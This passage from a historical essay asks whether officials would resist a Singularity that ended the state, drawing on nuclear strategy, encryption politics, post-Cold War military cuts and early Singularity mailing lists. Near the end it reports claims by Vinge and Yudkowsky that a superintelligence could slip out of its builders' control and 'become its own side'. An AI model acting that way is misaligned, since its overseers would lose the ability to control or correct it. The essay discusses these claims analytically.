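| 1948 | 50 |
| 1950 | 299 |
| 1955 | 2,422 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |
| 1967 | 31,255 |

The last figure is the peak. According to Deudney, the American and Soviet arsenals together had the explosive power of several tonnes of TNT for every person on Earth.

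### How the armed services answered

Once a single aircraft could destroy a city, it was reasonable to ask what armies and navies were still for. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, took up the question in "Implications for Military Policy", part of the book *The Absolute Weapon*. Brodie (1946) acknowledged that many intelligent people thought military policy no longer mattered. Until then, he wrote, the military's main purpose had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The first requirement was to be certain of hitting back after an attack. The forces for this could not depend on the cities, and their bombs and crews had to be dispersed and protected in advance because there would be no time to mobilise afterwards.

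Brodie had given the military a permanent job, because an army that exists to prevent war has to be ready every day, while one that exists to win a war can shrink when the war is over. The US Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, later adopted the motto "Peace is our Profession". Its longtime commander, Curtis LeMay, reportedly thought it laughable to build bombs in order not to use them, so not everyone there may have believed the motto. Still, it shows that officers could publicly welcome an end to war without embarrassment, provided that they were the ones keeping the peace. For the end-of-war reply to hold, officers would also have to welcome peace from a source that made them unnecessary.

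The navy faced that prospect from the air force in 1949. Money was tight, and the air force argued that its new B-36 bomber could carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union without help from ships. In April the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, cancelled the navy's planned giant aircraft carrier five days after the shipyard had laid its keel. The secretary of the navy resigned. Somebody in the navy secretary's office wrote an anonymous paper accusing officials of corruption over the B-36, but a congressional committee found no support for the accusations. That October senior naval officers testified to the same committee against the bomber and the strategy behind it. Newspapers called this the revolt of the admirals, and the air force collection *Fulcrum of Power* calls it the battle of the B-36.

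Some of the admirals objected on moral grounds, including Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who told the committee that bombing cities was wrong as well as militarily unsound. But the cancelled carrier was meant to launch aircraft with atomic bombs, and in the late 1950s the navy built submarines whose Polaris missiles were suited mainly to hitting cities. Arleigh Burke, who had run the office that prepared much of the navy's case in 1949, by then led the navy and was Polaris's leading champion. Ofstie may well have been sincere, but the navy as an institution stopped objecting to the strategy once it had a part in carrying it out. The admirals lost in the short run, when the navy secretary removed Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, for supporting his officers. The Korean War then led to a larger military budget, and the navy got its large carriers.

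The army had the hardest time. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they cost less than soldiers, and the army shrank from about 1.5 million people in 1953 to fewer than 900,000 in 1960. It looked for atomic weapons that soldiers could use. In May 1953 it fired an atomic shell about seven miles across the Nevada desert from an enormous cannon. A few years later it split each division into five smaller groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear attack, but abandoned this arrangement because it worked badly. In 1961 it began deploying the Davy Crockett, a portable launcher that could fire a tiny nuclear warhead up to two and a half miles.

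Army generals also argued that the other services had left a gap. Maxwell Taylor, who retired as army chief of staff in 1959, wrote that a country able only to threaten total destruction would have no sensible way to respond to a small attack. President Kennedy agreed and made him chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Taylor's argument served the army's interests, but it was also sound, since the bomb had not prevented wars in Korea or Indochina. When told they were obsolete, serving officers in the 1950s mostly asked for nuclear weapons of their own. A few retired generals campaigned to abolish the weapons decades later.

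### Herz changes his mind

The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 126 by 1968. In *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back much of what he had written eleven years earlier. Stirk reports that Herz now called the earlier essay somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality".

Part of Herz's explanation was technical. In the 1950s the superpowers had stationed bombers and troops on their allies' soil, blurring the line between their territories. Intercontinental missiles made those bases less important. The great powers also found that they could hardly ever use their nuclear weapons, so a small country was not defenceless merely because another state could in principle annihilate it. And people in the former colonies had struggled to get states of their own. In his 1957 theory, Herz had treated the state as a source of protection that people would abandon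 when it failed to protect them, and had left out how much they wanted to belong to one.

Many of the new states struck him as artificial and barely viable, and he suspected that it was almost too late for the new territoriality to take hold. But he no longer expected something larger to replace the nation-state if it failed, and now feared "genuine, raw chaos" instead.

Later history has supported the retraction more than the doubts. Holsti (2000), in *The Paradoxes of Territoriality as an International Institution*, argues that the territorial basis of the state has never been more firmly established. In the eighteenth century rulers sold provinces, swapped them and gave them away as dowries, and hardly any surveyed borders existed before 1659. Governments now treat borders as almost sacred. Holsti suggests that they may insist on them all the more because satellites, e-mail and migrants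 cross them so easily. He shows that the loss of protection did not have the political result Herz had expected. He does not show that Herz was wrong about protection, because his evidence concerns law and custom, and a border can keep its legal standing while missiles pass over it.

### *Report from Iron Mountain*

*Report from Iron Mountain* (Lewin, 1967) looked like a leaked government study of the dangers of peace. In the foreword, the writer Leonard Lewin said that a professor he called John Doe had sat on a secret commission of fifteen experts. Officials had asked it what problems the United States would face if permanent peace arrived. In his account, the commission decided after two and a half years that lasting peace was probably unattainable, and that a stable society would be unwise to want it.

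The report was a hoax. Lewin wrote it after the editor Victor Navasky and his colleagues at a satirical magazine noticed a news item about share prices falling on fear of peace. He admitted the hoax in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1972. The commission and John Doe were invented, although some conspiracy theorists still believe both existed. Lewin was mocking the cool style in which think tanks discussed nuclear war, and he imitated it so well that reviewers argued about whether the document was genuine.

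The argument behind the joke is that war is useful to a society for more than defence. Military spending props up demand, because a government can raise or lower it regardless of what consumers want. The draft keeps restless young men under control. Above all, a government's authority over its people rests on its power to make war, and no government could stay in office for long without an outside threat. The commission therefore recommends keeping war until something else can serve these purposes. Its candidates include a space programme with no limit on spending, deliberate pollution severe enough to frighten people, invented enemies and a modern form of slavery.

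A satirist made the book up, so it is not evidence of what officials believe. It still bears on the reply about the end of war, because officials might not welcome that end if war also secures obedience to their government and gives it a reason to exist. Schmitt had reached a similar conclusion in earnest.

American military spending fell from about $83 billion in 1945 to about $9 billion in 1948 without a depression or a collapse of authority, so war spending is easier to replace than the imaginary commission supposed. But the Cold War was beginning in those years, so the government did not have to manage without an enemy for long.

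Actual officials also wrote plans for disarmament. In September 1961 the State Department published *Freedom from War*, a three-stage programme that Kennedy presented to the General Assembly. By the end, countries would keep only the forces they needed for order at home, and none would be strong enough to challenge a United Nations peace force. The talks failed over inspection, much as they had in 1946, and some of the people involved probably never expected them to succeed. Even so, it would have been odd for a government to publish the plan if it thought peace would destroy it. The officials who proposed giving up national armies seem to have assumed, as Weber would have, that a state needs police more than foreign enemies.

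### What a bomb cannot do

The atomic bomb, often compared with superintelligence, threatened states in a narrower way. It could destroy a country, and so break a government's promise to protect it, but it could not collect taxes or judge lawsuits. Somebody had to own each bomb, guard it and decide whether to use it, and this work gave governments more secrets and more staff. A superintelligence might be able to govern as well as destroy, so it could replace governments in a way the bomb could not. The survival of states after 1945 is therefore weak evidence that they would survive a Singularity.

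The American monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949 is a poor guide for a similar reason. The United States did not use its lead to create a world government, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, among others, suggested using the threat of war to bring the Soviet Union into one. This was partly because of restraint and exhaustion, and partly because the nine bombs it had in 1946 could not have subdued the Soviet Union. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of four years, or much less, might become impossible to close because each machine would help design the next, which the bombs could not do.

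Officials' behaviour is a better basis for comparison, because it depended on what they believed. Cousins, Einstein and, in a sense, General Arnold had told them that the state was finished. The American government responded by taking legal ownership of the technology and making it secret, and the British and Soviet governments built their own bombs. The armed services competed for a share. According to the ownership reply, governments would treat a Singularity the same way. Hardly anyone in office tried to stop the research to save the state.

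Governments were able to control atomic bombs because a bomb does nothing until someone orders its use. The Atomic Energy Act had rules against spies, private owners and overreaching generals, but it didn't need rules to stop the weapons from acting on their own, as a law on superintelligence might.

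## 1988 to 2000: encryption, the internet and the end of the Cold War

Congress could make the atomic bomb a government monopoly in 1946 because building one took uranium and enormous factories, but encryption takes only mathematics and an ordinary computer. In the late 1980s a few American programmers began to argue that governments would therefore be unable to control encryption, and that the state would shrink or collapse as a result. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union broke up, and Western armed forces lost the enemy they had spent forty years preparing to fight. In both cases officials had reason to expect to lose part of their work.

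### Public keys and untraceable money

Older ciphers used the same secret key to lock and unlock a message, so two correspondents had to exchange the key safely beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this exchange. In public-key encryption, each person has two related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key will open it, and working out the private key from the public one would take too long to be practical. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Strangers can therefore exchange secrets and sign contracts without meeting.

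In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum added ways to hide who was dealing with whom. A message could pass through a chain of computers, each of which had only its neighbours' addresses. Chaum also designed a form of electronic cash. The customer disguises a token's serial number, the bank signs the disguised token, and the customer removes the disguise without damaging the signature. When a shop presents the token, the bank can tell that it is genuine but not who withdrew it.

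Timothy May, who had worked for the chip maker Intel, thought all this would transform government. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, he predicted that people would do business without knowing each other's legal identity, which would alter the state's "ability to tax and control economic interactions". Tax offices need to know who earned what, and regulators need to know who sold what to whom. When May posted the text online in November 1992, he said he had written it in mid-1988 and read it in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group that wrote and spread encryption software. Some cypherpunks also belonged to the Extropian movement, where some of the first arguments about the Singularity took place.

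May's manifesto claims that encryption will end the state. He wrote that the state "will of course try to slow or halt" its spread, citing national security, drug dealers, tax evaders and social disintegration. He thought many of these concerns were valid, since he expected anonymous markets in state secrets and assassinations, but he was sure the resistance would fail. In a conversation that Elon University lists among predictions from 1992, May said that in the long term "this stuff nukes tax collection". He answered "Encryption always wins" when the interviewer suggested that the tax authorities might meet every new disguise with a new method of surveillance.

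### Barlow's declaration and *The Sovereign Individual*

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that made it a crime to show indecent material to children online. John Perry Barlow, who had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, responded the same day from Davos, Switzerland, with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace and no methods of enforcement that its inhabitants had reason to fear.

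Near the end of the declaration, though, Barlow wrote that the inhabitants of cyberspace would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". On Weber's definition of the state, that concedes almost everything, because physical force can be used on the body of anyone online. In 1997 the Supreme Court, a branch of the government Barlow had renounced, gave him much of what he wanted by striking down the indecency rules. The title of Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* sums up a common later verdict. Barlow still defended the declaration in Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016), which described the fight over online copyright as perhaps his best example.

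James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London, made the fullest economic version of the argument in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). The book opens with a passage by the computer designer Danny Hillis about graphs that soar towards "The Singularity. The end of everything we know." Davidson and Rees-Mogg's own argument does not depend on superhuman machines. They thought that nation-states had grown large because organising violence on a large scale brought high returns, and that those returns would fall once people could earn and keep their wealth in cyberspace, where nobody could seize it. Governments would then have to compete for taxpayers and could charge no more than their services were worth, so they would lose the surplus that Lane called tribute.

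Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments' capacity to tax to fall by 50 to 70 percent. They expected governments to fight back with violence, "often of a covert and arbitrary kind", and to fail. Engelsberg Ideas' *The march of the sovereign individuals* quotes their line that "All nation-states are on death watch" and describes them as hardly able to hide their glee. They were advising people who wanted to pay less tax, which is a reason to be careful with their forecasts. Kirkus Reviews criticized the book's "myopic self-interest" at the time.

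### The American government's attempt to control encryption

American law already treated encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. From 1992 companies could get quick approval for mass-market products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. No law limited encryption inside the United States, but companies disliked making two versions of a product, so the export rules also weakened the encryption many Americans used.

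In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Its 80-bit keys made it far stronger than the products that companies could easily export, but the government would be able to get at the key. This arrangement, called key escrow, worked as follows:

1. Every chip had a serial number and its own secret key. Two government agencies each held one component of that key, and neither component was any use alone.
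2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new session key to scramble the conversation. The chip also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the session key, locked with the chip's own key. A further key, common to all the chips, locked the whole block.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap used the common key to read the serial number, and took it to the two agencies.
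4. The agencies released their components. The police combined them into the chip's key, unlocked the session key and listened to the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could send a false block of data, so that the telephones would still scramble the call but the police would get nothing useful from the block. A receiving chip would work only if the block passed a test, which relied on a checksum of only 16 bits. A user who tried blocks at random would find a false one that passed after about 65,000 attempts, which took roughly 42 minutes.

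Clipper's larger problem was that it was voluntary. Criminals could buy something else, and foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. Few people outside the government bought a Clipper telephone. The proposal resembles what the ownership reply would predict, since officials tried to supply the technology themselves and keep their access to it. Congress gave them more help in October 1994, when it passed a law requiring telephone companies to build networks that police could tap.

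In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption. He hurried because a Senate bill contained a clause saying that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages. Others put PGP on the internet, and it soon reached foreign countries. In 1993 customs officials began investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could send abroad without a licence and scan back into a computer. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

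Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules themselves in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and then that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. Two of three appeal judges agreed with her in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

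Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code if they notified the government. The software industry had lobbied hard for this with the support of many members of Congress, pointing out that foreign firms were already selling strong encryption.

May had predicted the resistance well, including the reasons officials would give. But FBI and NSA officials were mainly worried about losing wiretaps and foreign intelligence. They seldom argued that encryption would end the state, and none of the proposals that came closest to becoming law would have banned the technology. Commerce officials, legislators and judges had other interests, and they eventually prevailed. In this case, officials resisted the loss of one power, then gave way as it became harder to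 keep. They might not give way so easily if they thought their government's existence was at stake.

### What the state lost and what it kept

The state lost the power to keep strong encryption out of ordinary people's hands. By the 2010s popular messaging services were encrypting conversations so that the companies running the services could not read them, and police could not get the contents with a wiretap order. Investigators have partly made up for this by breaking into the devices at either end and collecting records of who contacted whom.

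Governments kept more control over the internet than Barlow had expected. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that a government rarely needs to reach every user, because it can pressure the companies that users depend on, such as internet providers, banks and search engines, if those companies have staff or property on its territory.

One of their main examples was a French case against Yahoo. In 2000 two anti-racist groups asked a Paris court to stop Yahoo from showing French users auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which French law forbade. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were. The judge appointed three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users from their internet addresses, and about 90 percent if it also asked people their nationality. Yahoo was already showing French advertisements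 to visitors from France. In November the judge gave the company three months to comply, after which it would pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo challenged the order in an American court, but in January 2001 it also banned most Nazi items from its auctions. It denied that the French case was the reason, which is hard to believe, since it had a subsidiary and assets in France.

Tax revenue is the best test of the larger forecasts. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, its members collected on average about 31 percent of GDP in tax in 1990, 33 percent in 2000 and 34 percent in 2023. In the United States the share was about 26 percent in 1990, 28 percent in 2000 and 25 percent in 2023. If revenue had fallen as far as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected governments' capacity to tax to fall, the OECD average in 2023 would have been between 10 and 17 percent.

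One reason they were wrong is that governments collect most tax from things that are hard to hide. Employers deduct income tax before they pay wages, shops add sales tax, and land can't be moved. Multinational companies do move large profits to tax havens, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg foresaw, but they rely more on accountants and lawyers than on encryption. Governments could also change the law, and many have agreed to exchange information about bank accounts.

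Something like May's anonymous market appeared in 2011, when the website Silk Road opened. People used it to buy illegal drugs with bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank. In October 2013 FBI agents arrested the site's operator, Ross Ulbricht, in a San Francisco public library and seized his laptop while he was logged in, so they did not have to break the encryption. This is weak evidence about a Singularity, though, because a superintelligent machine might have no body for the police to arrest.

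### How far the American military shrank

The armed forces faced a more direct loss. In his *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993), Defence Secretary Les Aspin wrote that the threat that had determined the size, weapons and budgets of American forces for 45 years "is gone". The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2003*, except the share of GDP, which comes from the US Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003).

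| United States | 1989 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty troops | 2,130,000 | 1,386,000 |
| Active Army divisions | 18 | 10 |
| Navy ships | 567 | 317 |
| Defence spending in 2003 dollars | $437 billion | $306 billion |
| Defence spending as a share of GDP | 5.6% | 3.0% |

The number of troops fell by 35 percent and spending by 30 percent. No general tried to stop the cuts by force, and Americans would have been astonished if one had. But in 1999 the United States was still spending about as much on defence as it had during the Cold War in 1980, when it spent $310 billion in 2003 dollars. The Army, much of which had been kept ready for a Soviet attack on West Germany, lost 38 percent of its people, while the Marine Corps lost 12 percent and kept all three of its active divisions.

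The military produced the first plan for the cuts, the Base Force, which General Colin Powell promoted as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 1991 he told a reporter, "I'm running out of demons. I'm running out of villains." *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources* (Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner, 2001) describes the plan as a 25 percent cut in active forces, partly in response to public demand for a "peace dividend". Its planners considered the remaining forces the minimum the country needed. Powell therefore accepted a large cut but tried to set a floor before Congress could choose a lower one.

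### The two-war standard

Aspin's review cut the force further, to about a third below its 1990 level. He replaced the Soviet threat with a list of "new dangers", including the spread of nuclear weapons, aggression by regional powers, the failure of democratic reform in former communist countries, and a weak American economy. He decided that the United States needed a force large enough to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. He reasoned that this would keep an aggressor from starting a second war while the country was fighting the first, and would be a hedge against an unexpectedly strong enemy.

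The Pentagon had first considered a cheaper standard, under which American forces would win one war while holding off the enemy in the other. Critics nicknamed this "Win-Lose-Lose" and "Win-Hold-Oops", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two at a Time*, and Aspin abandoned it in June 1993. Larson and colleagues found that the planned force hardly changed when the standard did, apart from improvements in areas such as transport. This suggests that the number of wars was at least partly a justification for a force whose size the budget had largely settled. The same magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003) supports this reading, reporting that Aspin announced his budget cut before anyone had worked out what the smaller force could do.

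Liberal critics told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the two-war standard was a holdover from the Cold War, while conservatives objected that the budget would not pay for it. William Perry, Aspin's successor, conceded that the forces would be unable to meet it for several years. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, and in 1994 the United States came close to war with North Korea over its nuclear programme, so the Pentagon had not simply invented two enemies to replace the Soviet Union. Cohen (2018), in *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*, calls such reviews political documents as much as analytical ones, and that seems right here.

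The armed forces also took on new work that many officers had not wanted. Larson and colleagues see little sign that the Base Force planners expected peacekeeping to take up much of the military's time, let alone favoured it. Powell argued against sending troops to Bosnia, and some of the strongest support for sending them came from civilians. By some accounts, operations of this kind in the 1990s tied up as many forces as a major war. By the autumn of 1998 the service chiefs were warning that their units were not ready for a large war, and from the 2000 budget onwards the government added $112 billion to the defence programme.

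### NATO, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet army

NATO also outlived its purpose. The United States, Canada and ten European countries had formed the alliance in 1949, mainly against the Soviet Union. In 1993 the American senator Richard Lugar popularised the slogan that it must go "out of area or out of business". In February 1994 NATO aircraft shot down four Bosnian Serb jets in the alliance's first combat. NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia at the end of 1995 to enforce a peace agreement, and in 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over Kosovo. That year it also admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

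Those three countries had belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the rival alliance under Soviet command, which its members dissolved in 1991. Bureaucratic self-interest cannot explain why NATO survived and the Pact did not, because the Pact also had a large staff, and its officers presumably valued their posts. The Pact ended because its members wanted to leave and Soviet troops no longer kept them in, whereas NATO's members wanted to stay and other countries wanted to join.

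Soviet officers are the closest case in this period to the end-of-state claim, because they faced the end of their own state. In August 1991 Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, the head of the KGB and other senior officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have moved much of the central government's power to the republics. These men foresaw the end of their state and used force to prevent it, as one would expect if the claim were true. But several commanders would not attack the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December Yeltsin and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union, and the army did not fight to preserve it.

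The officials who ended the Soviet state in 1991 had other states to run, and most of its officers soon had another army to serve in. A Singularity that ended every state would leave them without either, so their acquiescence in 1991 is weak evidence of whether they would accept a Singularity.

### The generals who called for nuclear abolition

In the best-known case of officers welcoming the loss of a military function, two retired American generals, Andrew Goodpaster and Lee Butler, called on 4 December 1996 for steep cuts in nuclear weapons, with complete elimination as the final aim. Goodpaster had been NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and Butler had led the Strategic Air Command and then the command that replaced it. In his speech that day, Butler (1996) described a "long and arduous intellectual journey" from being a staunch advocate of the weapons.

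The next day about 60 retired generals and admirals from 17 countries published their own statement. They called nuclear weapons a danger to "the very existence of humanity" and proposed that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads each, and possibly fewer. All the nuclear powers would then take their remaining weapons off alert and work towards having none. Seventeen of the signatories had been senior Soviet officers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Allies in the Bid To Ban Nuclear Arms*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Military Officers Join Scientists in Abolition Campaign* (1997) compared the signatories to Pugwash, the conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War had discussed disarmament.

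Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's head of policy, gave the government's position on abolishing nuclear weapons at a hearing in February 1997, published by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs as *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence* (1997). He said that spending on strategic nuclear forces had fallen from about a quarter of the defence budget in the mid-1960s to about 3 percent. He accepted abolition as an ultimate aspiration, but said that nuclear weapons were still essential against the gravest threats and that abolishing them in the near term was neither wise nor feasible.

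Goodpaster disagreed with him less than the headlines had suggested. He told the senators that nobody yet knew whether, when or how countries could prudently eliminate every nuclear weapon, and that arguing about it now was a diversion. He suggested that each nuclear power keep 100 to 200 warheads. He also said that some senior military colleagues feared that calling for cuts would belittle what the nuclear forces had done in the Cold War. Morison had found the same attachment to a weapon and its history among the naval officers of 1900.

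These statements are good evidence that people who have commanded the most destructive weapons may sincerely want to be rid of them. The signatories were retired, so they risked neither their commands nor their careers. Serving officers cannot easily campaign against their government's policy, and some may have agreed silently. But even the signatories did not propose abolishing armed forces. Goodpaster and Butler wrote that conventional forces could deter conventional attacks, and the larger group saw no conflict between abolishing nuclear weapons and each country defending its own territory. Most of them had spent much of their careers in armies, navies and air forces that would still have been needed without nuclear weapons. The end-of-war reply depends on officers welcoming a peace in which their countries would no longer need any of those forces, which nobody was asking them to do in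 1996.

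## 1993 to 2011: the claim and the reply among the first Singularity writers

A small number of people on internet mailing lists were discussing machines that might replace military commanders, at the same time as retired generals were debating how many nuclear warheads to keep. Most of the people on the lists were programmers, academics or science-fiction writers, and they wrote quickly for readers who already knew the subject. None of the messages described here gives the full end-of-state claim or the full end-of-war reply, so both have to be pieced together from remarks that different people made years apart, often while arguing about something else.

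### Vinge's governments in deadly fear

Vinge came closest to the claim in his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the "threat" (the quotation marks are his) and were "in deadly fear of it". Every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He was thinking of fictional bans like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* on machines made in the likeness of the human mind.

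Vinge argued that governments' resistance would fail. His sentence begins with "even if", so it does not predict that they would be afraid, and the danger he discussed was to humanity, not to the state in particular. He therefore gives no support to premises 3 and 4, that officials would foresee their replacement and value their institution above whatever came next.

That argument has a gap, because a government in deadly fear of a machine would hardly want to be the first to build it. Competition explains why governments would take every step that still looked useful, so the argument works only if they cannot tell which step is the last, or if they think they can control the result. Vinge did expect the decisive step to come as a surprise. His argument also depends on there being a rival, his "someone else". The Tokugawa shogunate held back gun-making for as long as it had no armed rival.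 A treaty that every major power could verify might hold back AI in the same way, but Vinge considered only laws and customs. Cadets and staff at West Point later gave the philosopher David Chalmers much the same answer as Vinge.

Vinge also argued that competition would undermine safety rules. He thought rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so rivals would favour the more dangerous kind. If he was right, the ownership reply has a problem, because competition to own a superintelligence would push states towards the versions that are hardest to own.

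In an aside, Vinge mentioned a possibility in which the state outlives its people. Given all that technology for building things molecule by molecule could do, governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". He credited this possibility to Eric Drexler, an engineer who had popularised the idea of such technology. Tilly's history gives the joke a serious basis. European rulers had to bargain with their subjects because they needed soldiers and taxes from them, and a government with automated factories and an automated army would need neither.

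### Gubrud on armed states

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote the most detailed early analysis of how these technologies would affect relations between states. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) discussed two of them. The first was the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could make almost anything, including copies of itself. The second was "artificial general intelligence", in one of the earliest known uses of the phrase. Gubrud used it to mean AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a person.

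Gubrud thought people, more than materials or technology, had limited the scale of war. They get tired, make mistakes and object to futile arms races. Once computers could replace human brains throughout factories and the armed forces, a government would have a war machine it could order into action "without delay or resistance". This part of his analysis contradicts premise 2, that a Singularity would replace government as well as defence, and fits the ownership reply.

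The danger would come from other governments with the same machines. Gubrud supposed that assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. Each generation a country missed would roughly halve its forces relative to its rival's. A country that started an hour late would be four generations behind and outnumbered sixteen to one, until both sides began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours. A government therefore could not safely wait to see what its rival was doing.

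He thought the finished weapons would also tempt each side to strike first. Huge numbers of small devices from both sides would share the oceans and the space around Earth. As their numbers grew, each would be closer to the nearest enemy device and could hit it sooner. A side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before the other side's devices could pass on a warning, since no signal travels faster than light.

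Nuclear weapons might not prevent this. Deep shelters, masses of small interceptors and insect-sized sabotage devices could make a limited arsenal useless, and a country that feared this could use the same factories to build millions of warheads. Herz had argued that the bomb destroyed the state's protective shell, and others had answered that the threat to retaliate was a new shell, but Gubrud expected that one to fail as well.

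He doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to settle the matter alone, because research was going on all over the world and gaining even a few years would be very expensive. The leading country would have at most those few years to decide whether to impose a world order, and he thought elected politicians would probably lack the nerve to attack a large nuclear power that had not provoked them.

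Gubrud called the world's division into armed sovereign states its greatest weakness. He proposed a single international security system that would place inspectors on national territory but let countries keep their own local laws and customs. He ended by asking whether people would abandon their warrior culture and "the vanity of sovereign self-defense", or cling to old institutions until a disaster surprised them.

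That question is close to premise 4, because Gubrud feared that officials would prefer their independence to a safer arrangement, as the American and Soviet governments had in 1946. But he expected them to resist arms control, not the research, and thought the American military would pay for much of that research. His account also lends little support to the end-of-war reply, because states have to make peace before the technology arrives instead of relying on it to bring peace. He noted that arms control has no natural supporters except a public anxious about war.

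In late 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, cited Gubrud against a paper in which the economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy with machine intelligence. Yudkowsky predicted that the growth Hanson described would probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind. Hanson replied that technology was changing much faster than a thousand years earlier, yet it was not clear that wars had become worse. His reply addresses the general idea that rapid change causes war, but not Gubrud's more specific reasons, such as forces that double in minutes. The better objection is that such rapid doubling depends on assemblers, which nobody has built. Gubrud thought AI alone would lead to much the same problems, since a fully automated factory could also build copies of itself, but he conceded that it would do so much more slowly.

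### The Extropians and the end of government

Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to extend human life and intelligence. Many Extropians were libertarians, and some, like the crypto-anarchist Timothy May, looked forward to the end of the state.

In January 1999 a member who posted as EvMick favoured the Singularity on the grounds that it was inevitable and would harm EvMick's enemies. When another member asked who these were, EvMick answered "My enemies are government" and explained that, from what EvMick had read, government would be badly hurt. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher in Stockholm, replied in *Singularity* (Sandberg, 1999) with a smiley and a remark by Duncan Frissell, who wanted a situation in which the government "gets lost in the shuffle" rather than its overthrow. Sandberg added that using singularities to get rid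 of bad government was "a bit like using x-ray lasers to sharpen pencils".

EvMick accepted premise 2 and welcomed it. Neither writer mentioned what officials would think, but an official who read the exchange would have learned that some supporters of the Singularity hoped it would hurt the government.

Sandberg's joke also suggests why the end-of-state claim is hard to test. An event large enough to remove governments would change nearly everything else, and might kill everyone. A general who believed that would have reason to oppose the research even without caring about the state. So if governments try to stop the research, that alone will not show that premise 4 is true.

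Two months later, in a thread on the basics of warfare, *MIL*, one contributor argued that only a narrow range of technology allows a large and pervasive state. With nanotechnology, the citizen "doesn't need a State at all" and can escape its influence fairly easily. The contributor expected "a very bad time" to follow, in which people living far too close together would use newly made weapons of mass destruction on each other. Hobbes also predicted that people without a state would fight one another. On this view the state might end and war might continue among smaller and more numerous groups, whereas the end-of-war reply assumes that the two would end together. The contributor cited Somalia as a place where people had rejected central government. Somalia's state had collapsed in a civil war in 1991, advanced technology had played no part, and armed factions were still fighting over what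 was left.

In *Indestructable Humans, Libertarian migrations, etc* (June 1999), Yudkowsky challenged the assumption that states could use such technology at all. He argued that intelligence is the only real weapon. In his example, Neanderthals with machine guns would still have lost to Cro-Magnons with clubs, who would soon have invented something better. He concluded that the side best at improving human minds would win a future war. He deliberately did not write "the side with the better AI", because he thought the AI itself would then win, as a superhuman intelligence built by one side would "very rapidly become its own side".

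If that is correct, the ownership reply fails, as it does on Vinge's view. In the message, Yudkowsky supported his claim only by stating that intelligence has its own goals. He later came to think that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goals, including ones its makers had chosen. On this view, a state could in principle own a superintelligence, but it would first have to solve the technical problem of giving a machine the goals it chose, which nobody had solved.

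### The Air Force study of 2025

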